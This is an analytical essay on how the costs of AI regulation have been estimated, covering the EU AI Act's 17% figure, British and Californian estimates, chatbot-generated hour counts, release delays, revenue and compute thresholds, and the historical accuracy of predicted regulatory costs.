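Under the headline *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*, the compliance site DataGuidance applied the percentage to "total AI investment costs" without mentioning high-risk systems. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, turned the other figure into a share of profit. Voss (2022) calculated that the cost would reduce profits by 40% for an average small or medium-sized firm with €10 million in turnover and a 10% margin. That is correct only in the first year, and only for a firm that sells a high-risk system, has no quality system and has costs at the top of the range. From the second year, the same firm would lose about 7% of its profits.

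Academic papers still cite these figures. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) write in *Red Teaming AI Policy* that bringing some AI systems and models into compliance could cost as much as €400,000, and that the Act could add as much as 17% to the development costs of affected projects. They limit the compliance claim to some systems but don't mention that the €400,000 figure is for a firm without a quality system. The original study also did not estimate the cost for general-purpose models, which have separate duties under the Act.

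*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) puts the cost at up to 17% of an AI system's total expense. It cites the clarification by Laurer and colleagues, which explains that even most high-risk systems would not bear the full 17%. A footnote repeats the €400,000 figure for some types of system. Both papers use the figures to motivate arguments about other topics, such as how firms might dodge the rules, so their authors had little reason to check them.

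"Up to" is also misleading because some firms could pay more than 17%. That figure is an estimate for an average firm that starts from nothing, and it omits certification and legal advice.

### The British estimate

The British government commissioned Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), which applied British wages to the task times and purchases in the EU study. It used a wage that only a quarter of science and technology professionals exceed. A similar cost per system would not independently confirm the EU estimate, because both use the same hours.

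Frontier Economics counted firms differently, starting with 1,506 British AI companies and assuming that small ones sold two products each, medium ones five and large ones ten. It then assigned each sector a level of risk and assumed, for example, that 20% of AI firms in a medium-risk sector would be high-risk. It agreed several of these inputs with the government department that had hired it.

In this model, banning some products outright damages the AI market much more than compliance costs do. Greater customer trust could offset some of the cost in the model, though Frontier Economics warned that the evidence on trust was thin. It also warned that rules covering companies that build AI for their own use could create large extra costs. These companies account for an estimated 40% of British spending on AI, but they don't appear in a list of AI vendors.

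### Promised savings and later deadlines

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying its digital laws. The measures could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, according to its *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025). That sum covers the whole package, which also deals with data, privacy and the reporting of cyber incidents. The AI Act's share is much smaller. Eunews (2025) reports estimated savings of at least €225 million a year from lighter technical documentation for smaller companies.

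That saving is still surprisingly large. The 2021 study estimated that the five requirements would cost all European firms a total of between €347 million and €726 million in 2025, so one change to smaller firms' paperwork would save between a third and two-thirds of that total. Either the AI Act's paperwork is much more expensive than the study predicted, or the Commission has overestimated the saving. Nobody can say which yet, because firms have not had to comply with the high-risk rules.

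The Digital Omnibus, the law that came out of this proposal, has since postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028. It may also reduce the number of systems subject to the full cost. It takes machinery out of the Act's direct reach and lets the Commission limit the Act where another product law has similar requirements, according to the Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence*. The new dates took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, six days before the old deadline. Companies that had prepared on time had already spent much of the money by then, so the postponement mostly helped those that had waited.

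It also delays any measurement of costs until 2028 at the earliest. The European Commission plans to evaluate the AI Act in 2029, according to its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025).

### California's privacy rules

California regulates some uses of AI through its consumer privacy law. Rules the state proposed would require a business to assess the risks before it sells personal information, handles sensitive data or uses automated systems for significant decisions. The business would also have to tell people when such a system will help decide whether they get a loan, a home, a school place or a job, and let them opt out.

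The state commissioned economists to forecast the cost. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), an article for the think tank AEI, describes their method. After talking to people in the industry, the economists estimated that a business would need 120 hours for its risk assessments in the first year. At $56.40 an hour, a blend of the wages of clerks, compliance officers and lawyers, that comes to $6,768 per business. For automated decisions, they assumed 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time, or $21,874 to $32,810.

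The privacy law covers 52,326 businesses, but the economists didn't know how many of them handled data in ways that would trigger the new duties, so they calculated the total for a quarter, half and all of them. The table gives totals for the risk assessment at the lowest and highest of these shares, using the state's estimate of 120 hours and the 400 and 580 hours that Rinehart got from two language models.

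| Hours per business | Cost per business | 13,082 businesses (a quarter) | 52,326 businesses (all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | $6,768 | $89 million | $354 million |
| 400 | $22,560 | $295 million | $1.18 billion |
| 580 | $32,712 | $428 million | $1.71 billion |

Covering every business at 120 hours each costs more in total than covering a quarter of them at 400 hours each. A threefold error in the hours can therefore distort a cost estimate less than a fourfold error in coverage.

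The state's economists averaged their three scenarios to get $207 million. Rinehart prefers the full-coverage figure, arguing that all covered businesses will eventually have to comply. But the rule applies only to businesses whose use of data creates a significant risk, so full coverage is an upper limit, not a central estimate. Rinehart's complaint about wages is stronger. A small business that can't do the work itself would hire a consultant, and at $148 an hour the same 120 hours would cost $17,760.

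Rinehart's ten-year totals are roughly ten times too high to be usable. The state expected risk assessments to cost $31 million to $62 million in each year after the first, which comes to between $0.5 billion and $0.8 billion over ten years, including the first. Rinehart reports $4 billion to $7 billion. For automated decisions, the state's figures give a ten-year total of $2.0 billion to $3.1 billion, while Rinehart reports $18 billion to $28 billion.

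### Language models as compliance officers

The 400 and 580 hours are chatbot estimates. Rinehart, who later wrote the op-ed on New York's RAISE Act, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play a compliance officer at a company subject to each rule and estimate the hours. For risk assessments, Claude and Grok gave 400 to 580 hours in the first year and 150 to 240 in each later year. ChatGPT gave 90 to 250 hours in the first year and 40 to 150 in each later year, while the state had assumed 120 and 18 to 36. For automated decisions, Claude and Grok again went well above the state's 240 to 360 hours, while ChatGPT gave 80 to 300.

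Rinehart took this as a sign that governments systematically underestimate compliance costs. But ChatGPT's ranges for the first year overlap the official figures, so the pattern depends on the model used. For later years, the models' estimates are all higher than the state's, which is plausible because a business must review its assessments whenever it changes what it does with data.

The models' answers have not been calibrated against real data. Rinehart took the idea from research in which language models imitated 1,052 real people after reading interviews with them, and the researchers then checked how closely the imitations matched those people. Rinehart's simulated compliance officers are not based on real people, so the same check is impossible. A fair test would be to ask the models about an older rule for which researchers have already measured the hours, and compare the results.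 Until someone does that, a model's 580 hours is a guess based on a large amount of text about compliance.

Official estimates are also a weak benchmark. Rinehart cites a 2018 review in which the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, examined 200 federal paperwork estimates. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often rely on the judgement of a single analyst. Where the models' estimates differ from the state of California's, both are uncalibrated guesses.

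### The $2 million to $6 million estimate for AB 1018

In *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, Rinehart (2025) later used the method on the July 2025 text of AB 1018, a California bill that would regulate automated systems that help make important decisions about people. Developers would have to assess each system before release and every year after, and submit to outside audits from 2030. Firms using the systems would have to inform people, let many of them ask for a human decision, and handle appeals.

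This time Rinehart asked four models, adding Gemini, and let each set its own wage assumptions. Gemini used $150 to $250 an hour, while Grok used $65 to $70. Most estimates came to between $2 million and $6 million per firm over ten years, with a low of $620,000 and a high of $8.3 million.

These totals don't match the yearly figures behind them. The highest first-year cost Rinehart reports is $132,000, for a developer. Ten years at that rate would cost $1.3 million, and even twice that is $2.6 million, far short of $8.3 million. If the tenfold error in the earlier article recurs here, correcting it would put the usual range at $200,000 to $600,000 per firm. Either way, the $2 million to $6 million estimate is unreliable.

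The economy-wide total is also uncertain because it depends on how many firms the bill would cover. When Rinehart asked the models which kinds of business those were, Claude listed 92 and Gemini listed 19. Rinehart then matched the lists to state statistics and multiplied the cost per firm by the number of firms in each category. Even if only 5% of firms complied, the estimated ten-year cost ranged from billions to the low trillions of dollars. Rinehart concedes that the method includes firms the law would not cover and that the estimates are sure to be too high.

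The bill's broad definitions still make its cost hard to forecast. California's water board warned that they might cover ordinary spreadsheets. The University of California's health system estimated that compliance would cost it $42 million at the start and $24 million a year afterwards, many times the modelled cost for a typical firm. An average per firm doesn't reflect the many systems that large organisations run. An organisation that would have to pay also has some reason to estimate high.

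### Why these figures don't transfer to frontier rules

The 17% figure is meaningful for systems that cost around €170,000 to develop, but not for frontier models. Renda and colleagues assumed that compliance costs rise in proportion to development costs, which is reasonable for a system worth two or three times their average. Under the same assumption, a $1 billion training run would have the compliance costs of 5,000 average systems, and would require the equivalent of 1,000 full-time employees just for oversight and record-keeping. The total would be $170 million, nearly seven times the $25 million a year that Scott Alexander allowed for a developer's safety testing.

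The €29,277 estimate also doesn't show what safety rules cost frontier developers. It is about 0.003% of the cost of a frontier training run. It covers tasks such as labelling data and explaining a decision to the person affected, but no tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Likewise, the one percent estimate for frontier developers doesn't apply to a company with 50 employees and a hiring tool.

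The number of companies covered also matters far less for frontier rules. In 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that developers of the most advanced models report to it every quarter, and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. It expected between zero and 15 companies to qualify, so the burden would be 333 hours each if all 15 did. For the same rule, Claude estimated 1,140 hours per company, ChatGPT 280 and Grok 380. Even Claude's estimate comes to less than $9 million a year for 15 companies at $500 an hour. The California total changed by $265 million when the economists changed their assumption about how many businesses the rule covered.

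## Delay, fixed costs and other losses outside the compliance budget

Compliance budgets for staff, testing and audits leave out what a developer loses by having to wait. For a company with a popular model, that loss can be much larger than the budget itself.

### What a late release costs

Suppose a new model would earn its developer $10 billion in the year before a successor replaces it, and a safety rule delays its release by 60 days. If the successor still arrives on its original date, the model is on sale for 305 days instead of 365, and the developer loses about $1.6 billion in sales. If the successor and every later model are also delayed by 60 days, the model still gets its full year on the market, and the developer earns the same $10 billion 60 days later. The loss is then mainly the time value of the money, about $160 million at a discount rate of 10% a year (the return the company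 could have earned elsewhere).

Scott Alexander allowed $25 million a year for a developer's testing. The lost sales, at $27 million a day, total about 65 times that amount, and the time value alone is more than six times it.

The $160 million covers only one model, but each later model would also arrive 60 days late. Over five such models, released one a year, the developer would lose about $670 million in today's money. The $1.6 billion assumes that customers buy nothing while they wait, but most would keep using the developer's older model. If that model brings in $6 billion a year, the loss falls to about $660 million. The lost profit would be smaller than the lost sales, because the developer saves the computing it would have used to serve the new model.

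A rule that delays a model's release loses the developer sales but usually leaves the next model's training on schedule, while a rule that delays training also pushes back the models that follow. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, recounts how Anthropic chose delays of both kinds in 2026. It held back its Mythos model from February to June, and chief executive Dario Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. It then moved the start of pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model from November to January.

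Nobody has published the financial cost of either delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the pretraining delay made headlines, but that is poor evidence that waiting costs little. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing, and some funds had to buy the shares that day because an index provider was adding them.

Developers also face delays without any safety law. In June 2026 Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. A suspension that long would cost the hypothetical model described above about $550 million in sales. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi argues that the government already blocks models ad hoc, and that a formal power which developers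 could quickly challenge in court would do less damage. If so, a law that created such a procedure might shorten some delays, and an estimate that attributed every delay to the law would be too high.

Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, calls proposals for an industry regulator a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences, because he expects models to queue for tests before release. The length of the wait would depend mostly on the regulator's staffing. If developers submit 30 models a year at random times and one team takes ten days to test each, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about 23 days before a test begins. A second team would cut the wait to about one day.

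The three state laws on frontier AI contain no such queue, and neither does the draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to block a model, and only if the model posed a near-term risk of a catastrophe on the scale that SB 53 defines. Sacks's objection therefore applies mainly to licensing schemes.

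### Amodei's waiting period

In November 2026 Amodei proposed that Congress make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait. The delay is meant to give people time to study a model before it speeds up work on its successor. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself and exempts safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

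This wait would slow research rather than sales, because the developer could still sell the model in the meantime. The length of the delay depends on how much the new model speeds up researchers. If it makes them 30% faster than the old one did, a 90-day wait loses them 27 days of work, measured at the old pace. They need about 21 days with the new model to make that up, so its successor arrives about three weeks late. The table gives the delay for other cases.

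| New model's effect on research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 30% faster | 3 days | 14 days | 21 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

Alexander's 2% allowance for compliance was equivalent to a delay of three to six days. A 60-day wait stays within that allowance only if each new model speeds up research very little. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, so a much stronger model could help considerably. The wait sets research back most when the new model would accelerate it most, and that acceleration is the danger Amodei wants to control.

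If only one developer waits, its rivals can overtake it. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If every rival waits too, nobody gets ahead by ignoring the rule, and customers have less reason to leave. Each developer then loses less, but customers do not, since everyone gets better models later. A company can therefore sensibly refuse to wait alone and still support a law that makes the whole industry wait.

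Such a law resembles an agreement among competitors to compete less. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei as saying that some forms of coordination between developers are legally difficult and need government support. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reports Sacks's reply that Anthropic and OpenAI were free to slow down by themselves, and his accusation that they wanted antitrust law suspended so that they could form a cartel. Sacks's warning about who would gain is fair, but he overlooks that either company would lose customers if it slowed down while the other carried on.

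A joint wait also saves less if some competitors do not wait. If the law covered only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own rule does, a company in second place could use each new model immediately until it caught up. Chinese developers would not wait. In June 2026, Sacks put America's lead over China at six to nine months and said that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. On that estimate, a three-week delay would use up about a tenth of the lead, and three in a row would use up a quarter to a third.

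### Fixed costs and firm size

A fixed cost is a greater burden on a small firm because the firm has fewer sales to spread it over. The table applies two earlier estimates to firms of different sizes. One is $1.4 million for the paperwork under an early version of New York's RAISE Act, which is the top of the range that language models produced. The other is Alexander's estimate of $25 million for testing.

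| Annual revenue | $1.4 million of paperwork | $25 million of testing |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 7% | 125% |
| $100 million | 1.4% | 25% |
| $500 million | 0.3% | 5% |
| $10 billion | 0.01% | 0.25% |

Testing is only partly a fixed cost, since a firm with one modest model would need fewer tests than a firm with ten powerful ones. The last column therefore exaggerates the burden on small firms. Paperwork costs vary less, because even a short report on a small model needs someone who understands the law.

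The three state laws deal with this by reserving their heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. Such a threshold can discourage growth near the line. If crossing it costs $25 million a year and the firm earns 20 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, it needs another $125 million of sales to cover the cost. Few AI companies would stay small to avoid this. A company whose sales quadruple every year goes from $10 million to $500 million in less than three years.

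A revenue test alone misses companies that spend heavily before they have much to sell. The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A new company that raised billions to compete with the leaders would be covered before it had any customers.

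That company would still be at a disadvantage. A $25 million testing bill is 2.5% of a $1 billion research budget, but only 0.2% of what Anthropic spends in a year on training, research and internal use. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complains that such rules let incumbents "close the club behind them". But this gap in the burden is small compared with the cost of the research itself, which keeps far more companies out.

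Exempt firms may still face indirect costs. Baker Botts advises companies that depend on advanced AI tools to discuss safety testing and incident reporting with their suppliers, because these are likely to affect future contracts. A start-up that builds on another company's model might then have to answer customers' questions about rules that do not apply to it.

### Sacks's objection to the 10²⁵ threshold

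In October 2026, Sacks criticized Anthropic's draft bill for setting its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that "as written" the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). In November he added that leading models use about 10²⁷ operations, 100 times the threshold, and that established companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

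Sacks is right that a fixed computing threshold reaches smaller companies over time, because computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year, a training run at the threshold that costs €30 million today would cost about €5 million in five years, which many start-ups could afford.

But the objection fails if the bill also has a test of company size. EconoTimes' account of Sacks's argument doesn't mention one. Baker Botts describes the draft's reach using the June framework, which covers a developer only if it meets the computing test and also exceeds the revenue or spending limit. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft translates that framework into legislative language. Under those tests, a start-up with $50 million of revenue and a €5 million training run would have no obligations. If the final text kept only the computing test, Sacks's prediction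 would be correct. The objection already applies to the EU AI Act, which has no revenue test for its duties on models above 10²⁵ operations.

Cimino publicly answered four criticisms of the draft, none of which concerned its effect on start-ups. Cimino's remarks about "risk thresholds" were about how many deaths or how much damage should count as a catastrophe. Another Anthropic official, Cesar Fernandez, addressed the general worry about start-ups in an interview with WIRED, saying it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold" of $500 million in revenue. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, suggested a lower revenue threshold of about $100 million, or research or capital spending of about $1 billion, and invited start-ups to comment.

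Sacks would have a stronger case against other parts of the June framework. The framework suggests that a government agency review the criteria every year, and that lawmakers might later replace the computing test with one based on what a model can do. If lawmakers also dropped the size test, the rules could cover a small company with an efficient but dangerous model. thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* reports a similar fear among opponents of the FRONTIER Act, a rival federal bill. The Act's licensing scheme applies only to companies with very large revenue and spending, but a regulator could change those limits. Anthropic's draft contains almost no power to write new rules, according to the lawyer Charlie Bullock, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

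A threshold that cannot be changed gives start-ups certainty but goes out of date. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds imperfect but necessary and recommend ways to update them, including by changing what they measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that regulators could keep a computing threshold current and would rather regulate large AI companies themselves, as American law does with banks and insurers. That design is safer for a small firm, because a fall in the price of computing cannot bring the firm under the law.

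### Opportunity cost

Free-market critics of AI regulation say that its largest cost is the products and companies that would have existed without it. These long-run losses come on top of the short-run costs, which are administering the rule and the output that firms forgo. AI may be a general-purpose technology like electricity, useful in almost every industry, so these critics argue that slowing its spread would forfeit gains across the economy. They cite forecasts that AI could raise world output by 2 to 10 percent.

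Such forecasts estimate how much AI could add to the economy, but not how much of that a rule would take away. Suppose AI will eventually add $1.5 trillion a year to the American economy. A law that delayed this by a month would cost about $125 billion, and a delay of one day would cost about $4 billion. A law that changed only some paperwork at five companies would cost almost none of it. The loss depends on the length of the delay, which the critics rarely estimate.

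Their main evidence is a comparison of America with Europe, which regulates technology more heavily. The seven largest American technology companies are worth 20 times as much as the seven largest European ones, and in 2023 American start-ups raised 165% more venture capital. But America led in technology before Europe had its AI and data protection laws, and Europe has smaller capital markets and many national languages, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of regulation. There is better evidence on the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, because developers launched fewer new apps after it took effect.

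The argument is stronger against broad rules on how AI is used than against frontier rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that rules on uses can burden AI developers too, because compliance costs deter customers from adopting AI. A hospital or small lender that faces an assessment for each system may keep its old software. It has no reason to report that decision, so the loss never appears in a compliance budget. Frontier rules can affect the hospital only through the price or release date of the models it buys.

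Regulating too weakly can also lead to losses. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has argued for modest transparency rules to avoid the reactive and restrictive approach that held back nuclear power. Clark's argument has the same weakness as the critics', since nobody can say how likely a harsh reaction is or how much modest rules would reduce the chance of one.

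### Differing state laws

Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in December 2025 aimed at blocking state AI laws, on the grounds that a patchwork of rules could stifle the industry. Opponents of state laws often cite the number of bills to support this argument. State legislators introduced more than 600 AI bills in 2024, but fewer than 100 became law, and many of those only commissioned studies or banned certain deepfakes. Companies spend some money on lobbying and legal monitoring for bills that fail, but nothing on complying with them.

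The cost of a patchwork of state laws depends on whether a company can comply with all of them using one set of practices. Frontier developers mostly can, because the laws in California, New York and Illinois overlap heavily. A company that meets New York's deadline for reporting incidents also meets California's, and the extra duties in New York and Illinois don't conflict with requirements elsewhere. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* takes OpenAI and Anthropic's support for the Illinois law as a sign that the largest developers don't expect a heavy burden. Those two companies can afford more than most, so their support is weaker evidence that the burden would be light for a new competitor.

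Broader rules are harder to combine because states can define the same terms differently. Suppose a company uses 20 AI systems in ten states, each with its own definition of an important decision about a person. Its lawyers must make 200 checks, compared with 20 under a single definition. At ten hours a check and $500 an hour, the checks cost $1 million instead of $100,000, before the company changes any systems. Bommasani and colleagues call harmony between states critical to reducing the burden on developers, though they also want states to be free to try new policies.

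A federal law would not necessarily make compliance cheaper. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and one critic whom thezvi quotes thinks it would replace almost all of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. That would save developers from having to compare similar laws. But the June framework behind the draft also calls for a public risk report every six months, regular outside evaluation and regular attempts to break into the company's own systems, so the federal rules could cost more to follow than the state laws they replaced.

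According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei has since written that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. Developers would then have to comply with both federal and state laws, and would save money only if states stopped adding their own rules.

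## How predicted costs of earlier rules compared with measured costs

Nobody has yet measured the cost of an AI safety law, so people who think the predictions are too high argue from older rules. Economists have compared predicted and measured costs for several dozen rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, knew of no review in which underestimates outnumbered overestimates. The gap between predicted and measured costs varies a lot from review to review, partly because some reviews used industry predictions and others used predictions by government agencies.

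### Hodges's 12 rules

In *Falling Prices*, a briefing paper for the Economic Policy Institute think tank, Hodges (1997) looked at 12 rules on pollution and workplace safety. All 12 cost predictions were too high, and 11 were more than double the later cost. The US Environmental Protection Agency reviewed this research when it began to check its own past predictions. It found Hodges's result unsurprising because Hodges relied on industry's predictions and industry generally has a motive to exaggerate (EPA 2012).

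Many of the predictions came from outside industry. Eban Goodstein and Hart Hodges described the cases in The American Prospect the same year, under nine headings. Only two, benzene and car air conditioners, clearly involve industry predictions alone. Under five others, including asbestos, coke ovens and cotton dust, a federal agency or its consultants made the prediction. Another, on fire-extinguisher chemicals, gives no cost figures. Hodges's count is therefore a poor test of how much industry exaggerates.

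Harrington and colleagues also object that some of the 12 comparisons set an early prediction against a later prediction instead of a measured cost. The comparison for the EPA's rule on toxic emissions from coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking, seems to be one of these. In 1987 the agency predicted a cost of roughly $4 billion, and in 1991 it predicted $250 million to $400 million. Goodstein and Hodges treat the drop as proof of overestimation, but Harrington and colleagues judged the agency's final estimate, made in 1993, too low per unit of pollution removed.

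Even when a rule's actual cost has been measured, the size of the overestimate depends on which prediction is used. In 1976 a consultant to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) predicted that a proposed limit on cotton dust would cost $700 million a year. The final standard was looser for parts of the industry, and the predicted cost fell to $205 million. A 1982 study put the actual cost at $83 million. The first prediction was more than eight times that amount, and the second was about two and a half times.

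A 1980 study commissioned by the EPA gives a cleaner comparison of industry with government. It compared predicted with actual spending on equipment for five rules. Industry's prediction was too high for four of them and the EPA's for three. Industry's overestimates were also somewhat larger, but the study had spending data only for whole sectors, so it is hard to tell how much of the spending was due to any one rule. A 2002 comparison of 17 rules on fuels and vehicles found that industry and the EPA both usually predicted larger price rises than occurred, and that the EPA's predictions were closer.

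### Predictions by government agencies

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson excluded industry predictions. For the 1999 version of their study, they consulted more than 50 experts and looked for rules that had both a cost estimate by a competent regulator and a fairly detailed later estimate, usually by an independent researcher. They found 25 such rules: 18 from the EPA or OSHA, four from California and three from other countries. They counted a prediction as accurate if the measured cost was within 25% of it, or within the range of error the agency had given.

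In their 1999 paper, Harrington and colleagues found that the predicted total cost was too high for 12 of 25 rules, too low for two and accurate for five. They could not judge the other six. The paper's abstract and conclusion give the number of underestimates as six, but that is the figure for unit costs in the results table. The 2000 journal version covers 28 rules, with 14 predictions too high and three too low.

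EPA and Simpson both describe the cost estimates for the remaining 11 rules as accurate. The 1999 version also had 11 remaining rules, but Harrington and colleagues could not judge the estimates for more than half of them. The same is probably true of some of the 11 in the journal version, so the study probably found fewer accurate estimates than later summaries suggest.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) got a much more even result in 2005. It reviewed 47 rules that five federal agencies issued between 1976 and 1995, and could compare predicted and measured costs for 40 of them. Two European reviews from 2006 covered fewer rules. MacLeod and colleagues studied British rules, and Oosterhuis and colleagues studied European Union environmental laws.

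| Review | Rules compared | Too high | Too low | Accurate or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodges, 1997 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Harrington and colleagues, 1999 | 25 | 12 | 2 | 11 |
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 | 28 | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| OMB, 2005 | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| MacLeod and colleagues, 2006 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2006 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The number of predictions judged too high depends on how much error a reviewer tolerates. In 1989, Dutch officials predicted the costs of eight areas of environmental policy, and a later study found that five predictions were too high. If errors of up to 25% count as accurate, two were too high, one was too low and five were accurate. Together, the eight predictions were 13% too high. Oosterhuis and colleagues attribute this accuracy to unusually good Dutch statistics.

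The reviews also share cases. OMB took nine of its results from Harrington and colleagues, who had taken several of theirs from a 1995 congressional study of OSHA. Asbestos, cotton dust and coke ovens appear in both Hodges and Harrington. Six reviews with the same tendency are therefore much weaker evidence than six independent studies would be.

### Why a total can be too high when the unit cost is right

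A rule's total cost is the unit cost multiplied by the amount of work the rule causes, and agencies often got the amount of work wrong. If a regulator expects 1,000 workshops to spend $50,000 each on ventilation, it predicts a total of $50 million. If only 400 do so, the total is $20 million. The prediction was two and a half times the actual cost, even though the cost per workshop was right.

The other 600 workshops may have had clean air already, in which case the regulator had the wrong baseline and the workers are safe. Or they may have ignored the rule, and their workers are still breathing dust. The accounts look the same either way. In both cases the rule also achieved less than the regulator promised, so its lower cost doesn't make it a better bargain.

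In the 1999 version of their study, Harrington and colleagues found that agencies had overestimated the total cost of 12 rules. For five of those rules, the agencies had predicted the unit cost correctly or underestimated it.

| Rule and date of prediction | Predicted unit cost | Why the total was lower than predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos at work, 1972 | Accurate | Workers' exposure was already lower than OSHA assumed |
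| Coke ovens, workplace rule, 1975 | Too low | Many firms did not fully comply |
| Lead at work, 1978 | Too low | Firms used protective gear instead of cleaning the air, and a fall in lead prices shrank the industry |
| Ban on the pesticide dinoseb, 1986 | Too low | The EPA let peanut farmers use another chemical |
| Reformulated petrol, 1993 | Accurate | Some states left the programme |

Goodstein and Hodges present the workplace rule on coke ovens as a striking success. OSHA's consultant predicted that three steel firms would spend $93 million on equipment and $34 million a year on running costs. In 1977 the firms spent between $5 million and $7 million in all. Harrington and colleagues say this was largely because firms did not do everything the rule required, and that the measures they did take cost more per unit than OSHA had predicted.

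The lead rule is similar. OSHA's prediction was 11 times the measured cost, the largest overestimate in Simpson's data. In 1994, 16 years after the prediction, the air in lead plants still contained more lead than the law allowed. The rule had some effect, because protective gear shielded the workers, but the plants had not done the clean-up whose cost OSHA had estimated.

The EPA and OSHA overestimated the reductions from their rules more often than they underestimated them. The EPA overestimated how much pollution a rule would remove in four of ten cases and underestimated it in one. OSHA overestimated the reduction in workers' exposure in five of eight cases and never underestimated it. The agencies' estimates of unit costs show no such tendency. In the 1999 version, the EPA's were too high for three rules, too low for four and accurate for four, while OSHA's were too high for three, too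 low for two and accurate for three.

Scott Alexander's estimate for frontier developers has the same flaw as OSHA's for asbestos, because it counts tests that the largest developers were already running as a cost of the law. The total cost of the EU's rules on high-risk systems could also be lower than predicted if firms ignore the law.

### Predictions that were too high from the start

Some predictions were too high because agencies estimated the cost of a stricter rule than the one they issued. Regulators often propose a demanding version, expecting to soften it after firms comment. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of 12 rules, all of which changed during this process in ways that saved money. They believe agencies often failed to update the cost estimate, especially when the change came days before publication, though they call their evidence anecdotal. The language models' estimate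 for New York's RAISE Act went out of date in the same way.

Agencies also overestimate costs on purpose. Staff in the EPA division that limits industrial water pollution told Harrington and colleagues that they normally try to estimate an upper bound. A company can challenge a rule in court if the agency has understated its cost. Many American pollution laws also require the agency to name an existing technology that meets the standard. The agency then estimates the cost of that technology, although firms may use anything cheaper that works.

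When an agency's figure is far too low, firms complain and the agency corrects it, but nobody has much reason to complain about a figure that is too high. The mistakes that remain therefore tend to be overestimates. OSHA overestimated the cost of its formaldehyde rule, and Harrington and colleagues think it would probably have corrected an error in the other direction.

These habits apply to official estimates of rules that agencies write under such pressures. Most of the figures in the AI debate come from bloggers, think tanks and consultants, whose estimates don't go through the same process. Even the European Commission's study of the AI Act was done before firms had a draft law to comment on.

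### Simpson's statistical critique

Simpson, an economist at the EPA, argues that none of these counts shows that agencies' predictions are biased. A method of prediction is biased if its errors don't average out to zero, so a method can be too high most of the time and still be unbiased if it is occasionally far too low. Suppose nine rules in ten cost $80 million and the tenth costs $280 million. The average is $100 million, so a regulator who predicts $100 million for every rule is right on average but too high nine times out of ten.

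Regulatory costs probably do have this lopsided shape, because the total is the unit cost multiplied by the number of firms. Occasionally both turn out high, and the resulting very high total pulls up the average. Simpson's simplest illustration multiplies two numbers that are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and about 59% of the results are below the average.

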